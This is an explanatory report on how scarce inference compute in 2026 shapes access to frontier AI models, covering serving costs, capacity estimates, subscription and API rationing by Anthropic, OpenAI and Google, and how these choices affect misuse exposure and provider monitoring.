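# How scarce inference compute shapes who gets the most capable AI models and what safety monitoring sees

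## Why capacity to run AI models is scarce and how it is rationed

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to answer users' requests. A company trains a model once, but it pays for computing capacity, or inference compute, each time a user sends a question, document or programming task. In 2026 people and businesses wanted more of this capacity than providers could supply, above all for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, therefore ration it, deciding who gets how much through methods such as pricing, usage caps, queues and vetting.

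A provider's rule for rationing capacity determines which people and organisations use the strongest models. It also affects safety, because it changes how easily someone with harmful aims can use a model and how much of the model's use anyone checks.

### From request to answer

Models process text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and providers measure and price use by the token. A model produces an answer in two stages, as Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla explain in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI. In the first stage, prefill, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel and store intermediate results for each one in a working memory called the KV cache. In the second, decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, using the cached results for all the tokens before it.

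Prefill is mostly arithmetic, but decode is mostly memory traffic because the chips must fetch the model's weights, the numbers set during training, for every new token. Emberson and Sevilla give the example of Kimi K2.6, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, running on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. The weights fill 500 gigabytes and the rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes a second, so one pass over the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds. An answer of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 passes, which take 868 milliseconds.

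Many users can share each pass, and this is what makes inference affordable. A further user with an input of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000 adds only about 0.5 milliseconds of memory traffic and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. Providers overlap the two kinds of work, starting one batch's prefill while another batch decodes, so the time for a batch of *B* users is whichever total is longer:

time ≈ max(869 + 0.5*B*, 1.5*B*) milliseconds

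| Users in the batch | Time for the whole batch | Rack time per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.87 seconds | 870 milliseconds |
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 9.2 milliseconds |
| 869 | 1.30 seconds | 1.5 milliseconds |
| 1,738 | 2.61 seconds | 1.5 milliseconds |

(The first row is somewhat too high. Kimi K2.6 uses only some of its weights for each token, and a very small batch need not fetch the rest.)

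Sharing the rack among more users reduces the rack time needed per answer, up to about 870 users. Beyond that, the rack has no spare computing capacity, so each extra answer adds 1.5 milliseconds and everyone in the batch waits longer.

### Why flat subscriptions need limits

A provider that is short of chips has a strong incentive to run its racks near that ceiling, where a customer who sends ten times as many requests takes up ten times as much rack time. Lennart Heim, a policy researcher who cofounded Epoch AI and later led compute research at a RAND center, gave a similar rule of thumb in the Scientific American interview *What is the AI compute crunch*, saying that using AI ten times more heavily costs the provider roughly ten times more. If ten times as many people each use it ten times as heavily, the provider needs close to a hundred times the compute.

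Earlier internet services did not have this problem. Heim gives the example of Google Workspace, where a heavy user costs Google little more than a light one, so a flat monthly fee for nearly unlimited use makes sense. Heavy users of AI can cost far more to serve. According to reports cited by Epoch AI, Apple lets some of its software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day. Over twenty working days, that comes to $6,000 at list prices, or 300 times the price of a $20 subscription. That gap is too large for any plausible profit margin in the list prices to explain. Customers who pay by the token cover the cost of their own use, but subscribers on a flat plan may not, which is why Heim sees rate limits (caps on how much one account may use a model in a given period) mostly on monthly plans.

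Counting requests understates the problem because long inputs need more arithmetic and a larger cache. With 25,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000, the rack in the example can serve at most 130 users, down from 869. AI agents routinely send long inputs because they carry out tasks in many steps and work from a growing record of what they have done. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, cites a finding by the model marketplace OpenRouter that a single agentic request consumes 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat.

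### How much capacity the world has

Emberson and Sevilla extended their estimate for a single rack to all 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips that customers had at the end of 2025, about 48,000 racks. They assumed that every chip ran Kimi K2.6 at a speed of at least 35 tokens a second for each user. They also allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass, raising total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. They then adjusted this theoretical estimate using 111 real test runs of a sister model, Kimi K2.5. In practice, the chips reached about 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated memory speed, which lowered the estimated output of one rack from about 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

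The world total depends on the length of the requests:

- 20 billion output tokens a second for inputs of 8,000 tokens
- 6 billion for inputs of 25,000 tokens, typical of coding agents
- 500 million for inputs of 128,000 tokens, typical of long coding sessions

Making the input sixteen times longer cuts output by a factor of forty, so no single number describes the world's capacity. The estimate is too low in one respect because it counts only Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. It is too high in another because it assumes that all of those chips are running inference, when many are used for training, experiments and other work. The companies that make frontier models also don't have most of the world's capacity. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute, and that the five best-resourced developers together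 probably had under half.

Demand is harder to measure, so Emberson and Sevilla used proxies. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, input included, and the newsletter Exponential View estimated the total for all providers at around 5 billion. Both figures had grown about tenfold in a year. Emberson and Sevilla also estimated that if the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily all used it as intensely as staff at Meta or Apple, their demand would be 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second.

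They estimated that inference capacity grows about 3.4 times a year, from new chips and better ones. Over two years, capacity then rises about 11.6 times (3.4 × 3.4) and demand rises 100 times (10 × 10), so the ratio of demand to capacity rises about 8.7 times.

Whether that produces a shortage depends on how close demand already is to supply. For inputs of 25,000 tokens, capacity is 6 billion and engineers' potential demand is 0.2 to 4 billion. At these growth rates, demand would overtake supply in four or five months if the high estimate is right and in about three years if the low one is. For inputs of 128,000 tokens, the high estimate of demand is already eight times supply.

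Epoch AI cautions that existing chips could have served all the tokens the world was processing in May 2026 with a model like Kimi K2.6, as long as requests stayed short or medium in length. It also notes that nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are, or how far price cuts drove the growth. Comparing token growth with capacity growth is also odd because Google must have had the capacity for every token it processed. If tokens grew tenfold while capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4 times, much of the difference probably came from smaller and more efficient models, as Emberson and Sevilla suggest.

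Efficiency is also the main reason to doubt that ordinary users will lose out. Emberson and Sevilla expect small, cheap models to match today's frontier quickly, so that most people keep what they have now or get something better, while the largest models go to uses valuable enough to justify their price. Prices for a given level of AI performance are falling faster than for any other transformative technology in history, according to a report summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. On this view, only access to the best current model is scarce, but that is the shortage that matters for who holds an advantage and who can do unusual harm.

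### Newer figures

Supply looks somewhat better than it did in May. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agents' workloads grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explained in *The Epoch Brief* that inference can improve much more from one chip to the next than raw speed suggests. If supply grows 4.6-fold a year instead of 3.4-fold, and demand still grows tenfold, demand will outgrow supply by a factor of about 4.7 over two years, rather than 8.7.

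Growth in computing capacity may be slowing, though. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in total capacity must eventually slow to the same rate.

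On the demand side, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reported that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. At that pace, revenue would grow six- or sevenfold in a year. Because prices per token are falling, token use must be growing faster than revenue, so tenfold annual growth remains believable.

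The compute shortage raised Anthropic's costs. Its revenue was 2.08 times its spending on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, but 1.72 times in the third. According to Sacra, an investment research firm, Anthropic attributed the drop mainly to $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute. Paying extra for capacity at short notice indicates that the company did not have enough.

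By late November there were signs that the chip shortage was easing, several of them collected by Parekh (2026) in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*. SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips, had cut its hourly rate for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 to between $10 and $12. Anthropic had decided not to renew a lease on about 50,000 older chips. Brokers told The Information, for *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had overcommitted to. But by Parekh's figures, rents for one common Blackwell chip were still 48% above their late August level, and Anthropic was giving up only old hardware. According to an overview of AI chips in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, updated on November 18, demand still exceeded supply. The worst of the general chip shortage had probably passed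 by December 2026, while the newest chips remained scarce.

### What serving users competes with

Capacity to serve users is scarce partly because companies choose to use much of their compute for research. The chips that serve users can also train models and test ideas, and Heim, citing recent reports, said that about 60% of companies' compute went to research and development. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) later estimated that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, and used more for research in 2024. If these figures are right, OpenAI could have about doubled its serving capacity in 2025 by stopping research, and a company with the split Heim described could serve two and a half times as much. No company does this, because it would have to give up developing its next model.

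As models get better at speeding up a lab's own researchers, the lab may have more reason to move chips from customers to research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a simple model in which progress in AI software is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is research compute. In this model, the progress added by an extra chip is proportional to (*L*/*C*)^0.55. If AI tools double the effective labour, each extra research chip adds about 1.46 times as much progress as before, until the lab expands its research compute. The gain disappears only once research compute has also doubled. It is hard to tell from outside how far labs shift compute for this reason. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs publish three things, one of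 which is how they allocate compute.

A company's own products also compete for compute. OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, as the number of developers using its coding assistant Codex rose to four million a week. According to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*, it did so partly to free compute. All of Sora's users lost the product so that another group, mostly programmers, could have more.

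Buying more chips is slow and risky. Chip factories need committed customers before anyone builds them, makers of gas turbines had seen a flat market for a decade, and memory was in short supply; Heim describes each supplier in the chain as unwilling or unable to multiply its output on request. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market prospectus that the market for compute is "intensely competitive", and that its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its rivals, might serve their own needs first. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion, some of them running for up to twenty years. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that the customers whose fees are meant to cover these commitments can leave at any time. A lab must often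 buy capacity before it knows the demand. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), buying too much reduces the profit margin, and buying too little sends customers to a competitor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that he would rather lose some customers for a while than bankrupt the company by overestimating demand, an approach that means planning for some rationing.

### Five ways to ration

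Every method of rationing picks out a different group of users.

- Price selects for those who gain the most money from an answer, or who simply have the most money.
- A quota, such as a rate limit, selects for light users, because it cuts off the heaviest ones whatever their work is worth.
- A queue selects for people who can wait, while priority access, a right to be served first or faster when capacity is short, selects for the customers a provider most wants to keep.
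- Substitution of a smaller model selects for people with hard problems who notice the difference and ask for the larger one.
- Approval of the user selects for those who can prove who they are and give a reason that the provider or a government accepts, which tends to favour established institutions.

Providers combine these methods, usually through access tiers, which are classes of customer with their own prices, models, limits or safeguards. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI added a $100 monthly plan below its $200 one and put new daily limits on a cheaper plan. That same spring, Anthropic made Claude subscribers' allowances run down faster in peak hours. Substitution is easier to overlook. ChatGPT's default setting, Auto, routes each question to either a large model that works at length or a quick, cheap one, and Anthropic began defaulting to Claude Sonnet, a smaller model than its best.

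An economist would expect capacity to be rationed mainly by price, and Heim thinks it eventually will be. For now, he said, companies prefer to limit use so that everybody gets the experience. Competition is probably a second motive, since every customer sees a price increase but only the few who reach a cap are affected by it. Emberson and Sevilla also predicted that tokens from large models would become more expensive. That had not happened at Anthropic by late November. Its token prices had fallen by about half since late August, according to Parekh's figures, even though chip rents had risen over the same months.

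### Misuse exposure and monitoring coverage

Rationing affects safety through two quantities. The first is misuse exposure, which is how easily, and on what scale, people intending serious harm can get a capable model to help them. A strict quota can limit the scale of misuse without making it much harder to get help. It hinders someone who wants a hundred agents attacking computer networks for a week, but hardly affects someone who needs one dangerous answer.

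Approval is the only one of the five methods that depends on what the user intends. Criminals with enough money or patience can pay or queue for access. Prices would have to be very high to keep serious attackers out. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which a freely downloadable model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Verified access directly makes it harder for attackers to get a model, because the provider or a government must first check who the user is and what the use is for, but its effectiveness depends on the quality of that check.

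Monitoring coverage is how much of a model's use someone can check for misuse, and how thoroughly they can check it. It has three parts, and a provider can be strong in one while lacking another entirely.

The first is checking each request as it arrives, usually with a safety classifier. This is a program, often a smaller model, that examines requests and answers for dangerous content and can stop an answer before the user sees it. It also needs inference compute, so it uses chips that could otherwise serve paying customers.

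The second part is data retention, which means keeping prompts and answers for a set time. Someone planning an attack can divide the work into requests that each look harmless and spread them over weeks or over several accounts. The provider can connect those requests afterwards only if it has kept them. Some business customers have zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers once it has processed them.

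The third part is human review. A request to break into a server may come from a thief or from a security tester hired by the server's owner, and the text alone often does not show which. A person who reads the surrounding conversation and knows something about the customer is more likely to tell them apart. Reviewers are few and slow, so they mainly see what a classifier has flagged, and they need records to read. If a customer has zero data retention, a classifier can therefore check every request, but nobody can link the requests or review them later. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it where its maker cannot see the requests, so the maker has none of the three parts.

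## Claude subscriptions in 2026: usage limits and the staged release of Fable 5

Anthropic sells Claude to individuals by monthly subscription. Because the fee does not rise with use, most paid plans have two usage limits, one that resets every five hours and one every week. Anthropic does not state either limit as a number of messages, because the number a user can send depends on the model, the length of the conversation and any attached files. Programmers tend to reach the limits first, because Claude Code, the company's coding agent, draws on the same allowance as ordinary chat.

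### Peak hours and third-party tools

In late March 2026, some heavy users reported reaching their five-hour limit in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that sessions would use up their allowance faster at peak times, which Tech Brew reported as 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays. The same subscription fee therefore bought less use during those hours.

How much the peak-hour restrictions affected users depended partly on where they lived. In summer, the window covered most of the working day in New York but closed at 11 a.m. in California. It ran from 1 p.m. to 7 p.m. in London and opened at 9 p.m. in Tokyo, so a programmer there could work a full day before it began. Anthropic seems to have dropped the rule since. In *The Raise That Is a Cut*, the software blogger paddo (2026) lists the removal of peak-hour restrictions among the company's capacity decisions of the year but gives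 no date.

Around the same time, Anthropic blocked some third-party tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from using flat-rate allowances, as Scientific American reported. The block curbed some of the heaviest use, since an agent can send requests all day, and steered subscribers towards Anthropic's own apps. OpenAI later moved the other way, starting a limited preview in September that lets some subscribers use their ChatGPT allowance in participating apps.

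In May, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits. From May 13, it also raised the weekly limits by 50%, originally planning to keep the increase for two months.

### Fable 5 reaches subscribers in stages

On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had released to the general public. It cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Customers who paid by the token had full access that day. Subscribers got a trial until June 22. After that they would need usage credits, prepaid funds that Anthropic draws down at token prices.

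Anthropic said it expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict". It preferred to give subscribers early access in stages rather than make them wait, and it aimed to make Fable a standard part of subscriptions once capacity allowed. Treating subscribers and token customers differently fits that reasoning, since only token customers pay more if they use more than forecast.

After Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June and then restored it, subscribers were due to lose their included access at the end of July 7. Hours before that deadline, the company extended access to July 12, according to Android Authority (2026), and on July 12 it extended access again to July 19. From July 20, it made the model a lasting part of Max plans and premium Team seats, for up to 50% of the weekly limit. Subscribers on Pro and standard Team seats could use it only through credits, and Anthropic gave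 eligible ones a one-time $100 credit.

The number of requests a $100 credit covers depends on their length. At the launch price, a question with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output costs 13 cents, so the credit pays for about 770. With 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of coding agents, a request costs 30 cents before any discount for repeated input, and the credit pays for about 330. An agent making 100 such requests a day would use it up in under four days. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* concluded that Pro and Team Standard subscribers had effectively lost access. That is fair for programmers but too strong for people who only occasionally ask a hard question.

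Max subscribers lost little that day. They could still spend up to half their weekly limit on Fable, as they could during the trial, and Anthropic extended the temporary 50% increase in limits, which was due to end on July 19.

Capacity was probably only part of the reason Anthropic changed its plan. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argued that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made it untenable to keep Fable out of subscriptions, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without the company's best model. Competition explains the late extensions better than a schedule set by chip deliveries does. Capacity still explains why Anthropic capped Fable at half the limit and left it out of the $20 plan. Willison also wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to serve the extra demand.

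### The September change in weekly limits

By late August Anthropic had moved the end of the temporary increase from July 13 to July 19, then to August 31, then to September 13. On August 29 it announced that it would permanently raise Claude Code's standard weekly limits by 25% from September 14. In the same thread it said the new limits would be 17% lower than the current, temporarily increased limits.

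Both figures are correct. If the old standard limit is 100, the temporary one was 150 and the new one is 125:

- compared with the old standard, (125 − 100) / 100 = a 25% rise
- compared with the day before the change, (150 − 125) / 150 = a 17% cut

The monthly fee didn't change, so for a subscriber who used the whole allowance, the price per unit fell by a third in May and rose by 20% in September, ending 20% below where it started. A Max subscriber's ceiling for Fable fell from 75 units to 62.5.

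Paddo thinks that the limit sets the real price of a flat plan, and that after four months users had reasonably come to treat 150 as normal. Either way, I find no false statement in the announcement, but subscribers could not check what it meant for them because Anthropic has not published the allowances in tokens (Saini, 2026, *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*).

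### How Anthropic offers Fable now

Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and, on November 9, Fable 5.2. Both follow the July terms, apart from some temporary extra usage after the 5.2 launch, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. The individual plans compare as follows, with usage given as a multiple of Pro's allowance.

| Plan | Monthly price | Five-hour allowance | Weekly allowance | Fable |
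| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | $0 | Limited | Limited | No |
| Pro | $20 | 1 | 1 | Through credits only |
| Max | $100 | 5 | 5 | Up to half the weekly allowance |
| Ultra | $200 | No limit for verified accounts | 10 | Up to half the weekly allowance |

All three paid plans cost $20 per unit of weekly allowance, so there is no bulk discount. The more expensive plans add Fable, longer uninterrupted sessions and priority when traffic is high. Anthropic's pricing table shows Pro without that priority, though its help page for Pro lists it as a benefit. Fable also uses up the allowance faster than other Claude models do, so half the allowance used on Fable gives far fewer than half the answers that the full allowance would give on another model.

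### ChatGPT's plans and automatic choice of model

OpenAI divides its models differently. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, is for demanding professional work, and GPT-6.2 Sol is for everyday use. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that Plus subscribers got both on the first day in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer jobs. In the ordinary chat window, Plus subscribers can use only Sol, and Astra requires a Pro plan. Still, Plus costs less than the $100 Pro plan and includes OpenAI's best public model for agentic work, while Claude's $20 plan charges separately for every Fable request.

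Above Plus, OpenAI sells Pro plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month. Only the $500 plan includes Astra Ultrafast, a faster service for the same model, and subscribers on the cheaper Pro plans cannot buy access to it with credits. In September, OpenAI also planned to cut the usage included in the $200 plan. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), it cancelled that cut on October 29 and doubled the Work and Codex allowances of the $100 and $500 plans.

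ChatGPT can also save compute by changing the model during a conversation. In March, OpenAI (2026) made GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* now describes a looser version of this practice, in which the service "may continue with another available model" after users reach a Thinking limit. A subscriber can therefore ask for the stronger model and get a weaker one. For a casual question, that is better than being locked out, but it is a worse outcome for someone checking a contract who does not notice the change.

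On OpenAI's Plus and Pro plans, the quick setting, Instant, no longer switches automatically to a higher level of thinking for complex questions, even if the user types "think harder". Subscribers now choose the level with a slider, which gives them more control, but those who never move it get quick answers even to hard questions.

Claude subscribers who reach their Fable limit decide whether to buy credits or switch models. Fable does switch models automatically for safety reasons. At launch, whenever its safety classifiers flagged a request, Fable 5 passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user.

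### What free users can reach

Free ChatGPT users have had unlimited everyday text chats since August, subject to safeguards against abuse. They use Luna, a model below Sol in the range, and can press a Think button to give it more time. OpenAI's October release notes list GPT-6 Luna for free users, but its *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still named GPT-5.6 Luna in early December. File uploads, images and data analysis have separate limits, and users in some countries see advertisements. ChatGPT had 1 billion weekly users in total, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

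Claude's free plan offers two smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku, with usage limits that Anthropic does not quantify. It excludes Opus, Fable and Claude Code. Free users can't buy credits, so anyone who wants to use Fable in the Claude app must subscribe for $20 and then buy credits as well. Anthropic límits free users by both model quality and amount of use, while OpenAI limits them mainly by model quality.

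### Who gains from these rules

People with more money gain most, and the price is harder to afford where salaries are lower. A Max subscription costs $1,200 a year, which is 2% of a $60,000 salary and 20% of a $6,000 one. Anthropic adjusts Pro's monthly price by region, but it has no standing discount for individuals on any plan. These prices indicate who can afford frontier access, but finding out who buys it would require data on subscribers' incomes and countries.

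An employer can cover the full cost of a worker's subscription. A standard Team seat has 1.25 times Pro's allowance per session and a premium seat has 6.25 times, and each also has a weekly limit. The employer also decides what its staff may use. Enterprise administrators can keep Fable 5.2 switched off, and on Team plans only premium seats include it without extra charge.

Flexible working hours still help, but less than they did before the peak-hour rule ended. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* advises subscribers to plan intensive work around their five-hour windows. This is easy for someone who can stop at noon and resume in the evening, but someone with a five o'clock deadline may have to buy credits. Verified Ultra subscribers do not need to plan around the windows.

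Free seats for scientists are an exception to selection by price. In October OpenAI opened applications for its Rosalind Academic Plan, which gives an approved life-sciences lab up to 30 ChatGPT Business seats at no cost for up to 12 months. The head of the lab must apply, and only labs at US universities are eligible. Access to GPT-Rosalind itself requires a further trusted-access approval. Approval replaces price as the barrier, so the plan helps a poor lab at an American university but not an equally poor one in Nairobi.

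Biologists could not guarantee access to the best Claude model at any price either, because at launch Fable 5 redirected most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

### Whether a paywall reduces misuse

A paywall restricts people who want to cause harm on a whim, but won't spend $20 on it, to the weaker free models. It does little to stop anyone who expects to profit. Anthropic expected people who could gain financially from cyberattacks to work at getting around Fable's safeguards, and a month of Ultra costs a fifth of the roughly $1,000 spent on each working Firefox attack in the experiment described earlier.

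Payment also leaves a record, which can help identify a customer after an incident but reveals little about the customer's purpose. Ultra accounts with "verified" status are exempt from the five-hour limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic取消Claude Ultra已验证账户5小时限额，周度用量限制仍保留* (2026), reported that Anthropic's system grants this status automatically, using information such as account and payment history. Someone who pays reliably could pass that check and still use the model to write malware. Anthropic also asks some users for a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, according to a forum thread titled *Claude may require identity verification in some cases*. These tie an account more firmly to a person, but they still don't establish what the person wants the model for.

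A direct test would compare rates of detected misuse between free and paying accounts on the same model. Neither company's plan documents include these rates, so the argument for a deterrent effect relies on reasoning about cost, and that reasoning is weakest for the most serious attackers.

Paid plans may even make large-scale misuse easier. A strict weekly limit would cap how much work one account could give Fable, but subscribers can buy credits to keep working past the limit, and they can set their monthly spending on credits to "unlimited". Only an attacker's budget and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers would then constrain the misuse.

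## Business access: paying for priority, and when a provider favours its own products

Companies that build AI into their own software usually pay by the token for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send requests to a model. API customers face limits on tokens per minute and monthly spending rather than a weekly allowance. They can pay extra for speed or accept a delay for a discount. Many also compete with their supplier. For example, Cursor sells a coding tool that runs on Claude, while Anthropic sells its own coding tool, Claude Code.

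### Limits that rise with past spending

OpenAI moves customers up automatically as their total purchases grow. OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives these terms for its larger models:

| Tier | Total purchases needed | Monthly usage limit | Tokens per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build | $5 | $500 | 1 million |
| Launch | $100 | $5,000 | 4 million |
| Grow | $500 | $200,000 | 40 million |

For a new customer, the monthly limit matters more than the limit per minute. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, so a Build customer sending a million tokens a minute would use up $500 in about an hour. But customers can reach the top tier with $500 of purchases, and few businesses would struggle to spend that much.

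Anthropic relies more on track record. According to its *Rate limits*, it assigns tiers by usage history and account standing, with monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000, and tells customers that no deposit or purchase will move them up. Its limits are tightest for its best public model, Fable 5.2. A customer in the lowest standard tier can send it 500,000 input tokens a minute, a quarter of the limit for Opus 5.5. Google assigns tiers by cumulative spending and account age, according to a copy of its billing page published by Tech Dev Notes (2026).

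These rules favour established customers over new ones, even new ones with money. OpenAI and Anthropic also limit how quickly usage can grow. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that once traffic reaches a million input tokens a minute, it should grow by at most 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a company whose app suddenly became popular would need about two and a half hours to go from 1 million to 40 million input tokens a minute.

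Both companies present the limits partly as protection against abuse. The limits slow down a criminal with a new account, but at OpenAI someone who escapes detection can buy a much higher limit for $500. The limits also apply to a whole organisation, not to each person who uses its app. OpenAI advises its customers to set their own limits for individual users and to consider manually reviewing those who exceed them. Much of the work of noticing suspicious users therefore falls to the business that runs the app.

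### One job at each service level

Suppose a law firm wants a model to summarise 1,000 contracts, each requiring 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The job uses 8 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's standard price is $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the job costs 8 × $8 + 1 × $40 = $104. The table uses prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Pricing*, without discounts for repeated input.

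| Service level | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batch (delayed) | $52 | $52 | $26 |
| Within 8 hours | $62.40 | – | – |
| Within 2 hours | $72.80 | – | – |
| Standard | $104 | $104 | $52 |
| Fast or priority | $208 | $208 | $91–$104 |
| Ultrafast | $312, then $624 from March 2027 | – | – |

The Gemini column is less certain. It applies Google's general discounts and premiums to standard prices of $4 and $20, which Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) gave as the rates from December 1. Until then Google charged half as much, as Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026) also reported, so costs doubled for a business that had planned around the November price. The batch price Google lists for another model will also double in January.

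The premium buys different things from different companies. OpenAI's Fast mode, called priority processing until July 30, offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed. Anthropic's Fast mode offers the same gain in output speed from the same model, with no change in its abilities. Running faster can use a lot of capacity. In the earlier rack example, serving 100 users at once instead of 869 shortens the wait by less than a third, but each answer takes six times as much rack time.

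Customers who pay Google's premium get a better place in the queue. Other traffic never displaces their priority requests, according to Google's *Gemini API optimization and inference*. At launch, according to Google's *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API*, Google offered this service only to projects in its second and third paid tiers, so a new customer could not buy it.

Paying OpenAI's or Google's premium doesn't guarantee fast service. OpenAI may process some fast requests at standard speed if a customer's traffic rises too quickly, and it offers no guaranteed response time for GPT-6 Astra in Fast mode. Google does much the same when a customer exceeds its priority limits. Both companies charge only the standard rate for the slower requests, a rule that Google's *Priority inference* sets out. Customers that must keep their data in the European Union can't use Fast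 mode with GPT-6 Astra.

Delayed processing lets a provider use chips that would otherwise sit idle. Google's *Flex inference* describes a half-price service that runs on off-peak capacity, which Google can withdraw when it needs the chips. It also describes a batch service with a 24-hour turnaround. OpenAI's *Flex processing* describes a similar service as slower and occasionally unavailable, and OpenAI is winding it down. OpenAI now offers a 30% discount on its newest models for jobs that can wait up to two hours, and 40% for jobs that can wait up to eight.

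These discounts make the best models cheaper for summarising documents, but they are of little use to agents, which need one answer before they can send the next request. An agent that took 100 steps and waited two hours at each would need more than eight days. The delay also makes discounted processing unattractive to someone using an agent to break into a network, but discounted processing still suits an attacker who wants to search a large body of code for flaws.

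### Reserving capacity

Large customers can buy capacity in advance. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* lets enterprise customers reserve a dollar amount of usage per minute for a particular model. OpenAI promises this capacity even at peak demand, and it comes on top of the customer's ordinary limits. A company that reserves $2 a minute and uses $2.75 in some minute pays the usual rate for the extra $0.75. At list prices, reserving $2 a minute around the clock adds up to $86,400 over 30 days.

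Anthropic used to sell a similar service, Priority Tier, which put a customer's requests ahead of everyone else's and aimed for 99.5% uptime in return for a commitment of one to twelve months. According to Anthropic's *Service tiers*, the company now honours only existing commitments, which don't cover many of its newer models. New customers who want committed capacity must ask the sales team. When chips are short, reserved capacity shifts the risk of delay to customers without it, including small firms that pay the full standard price.

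### Why different prices can be efficient

Charging different customers different amounts can leave all of them at least as well off. Suppose a provider can process 100 jobs during the day and 100 overnight. A hundred customers each have an urgent job, worth $5 if it runs during the day and nothing if it runs overnight. Another hundred each have a job worth $2 at either time.

If the provider charges everyone $1 and fills its daytime slots at random, it completes about 50 of the 100 urgent jobs and all 100 patient ones, worth $450 in total. If it instead charges $2.50 by day and $1 overnight, the patient customers wait, every urgent job gets done, and the total value rises to $700. Each urgent customer gains $2.50 for certain, compared with an even chance of gaining $4 before. Each patient customer still gains $1, and the provider's revenue rises from $150 to $350.

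This argument holds only if what people pay reflects how much the job matters, but a rural hospital with an urgent question may bid less than a bank with a trivial one. The provider also wants profit, so its prices can differ from the efficient ones.

Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Alex Smolin analysed that motive in *The Economics of Large Language Models* (2025). In their model, a monopolist can't see how much each user's tasks are worth, so it offers a menu of plans and lets users choose. The most profitable menu can consist of two-part tariffs, each with a fixed fee and a price for usage, with higher markups for more intensive users.

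Such a seller also has a reason to make its cheap service worse than it needs to be. If batch jobs always came back in ten minutes, many customers with fairly urgent work would stop paying the standard price. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay comes from busy chips and how much from this motive. Competition limits how far a seller can go, because customers can switch to another provider. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to watch each other closely, since Astra and Fable have identical prices at three service levels.

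### When the supplier is also a rival

Business customers face an added risk when their provider sells a competing product. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a single provider that sells access to several identical rivals and also runs its own app. The provider sets each app's quality of service on a scale from 0 to 1, which covers speed, capacity, context length and features. Better service costs more to supply, and consumers choose between the apps on quality and price.

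The difference in service that earns the provider the most profit is:

Δq* = (1/γ){α·m·s_U[(1 − s_U) + s] − pρη/q}

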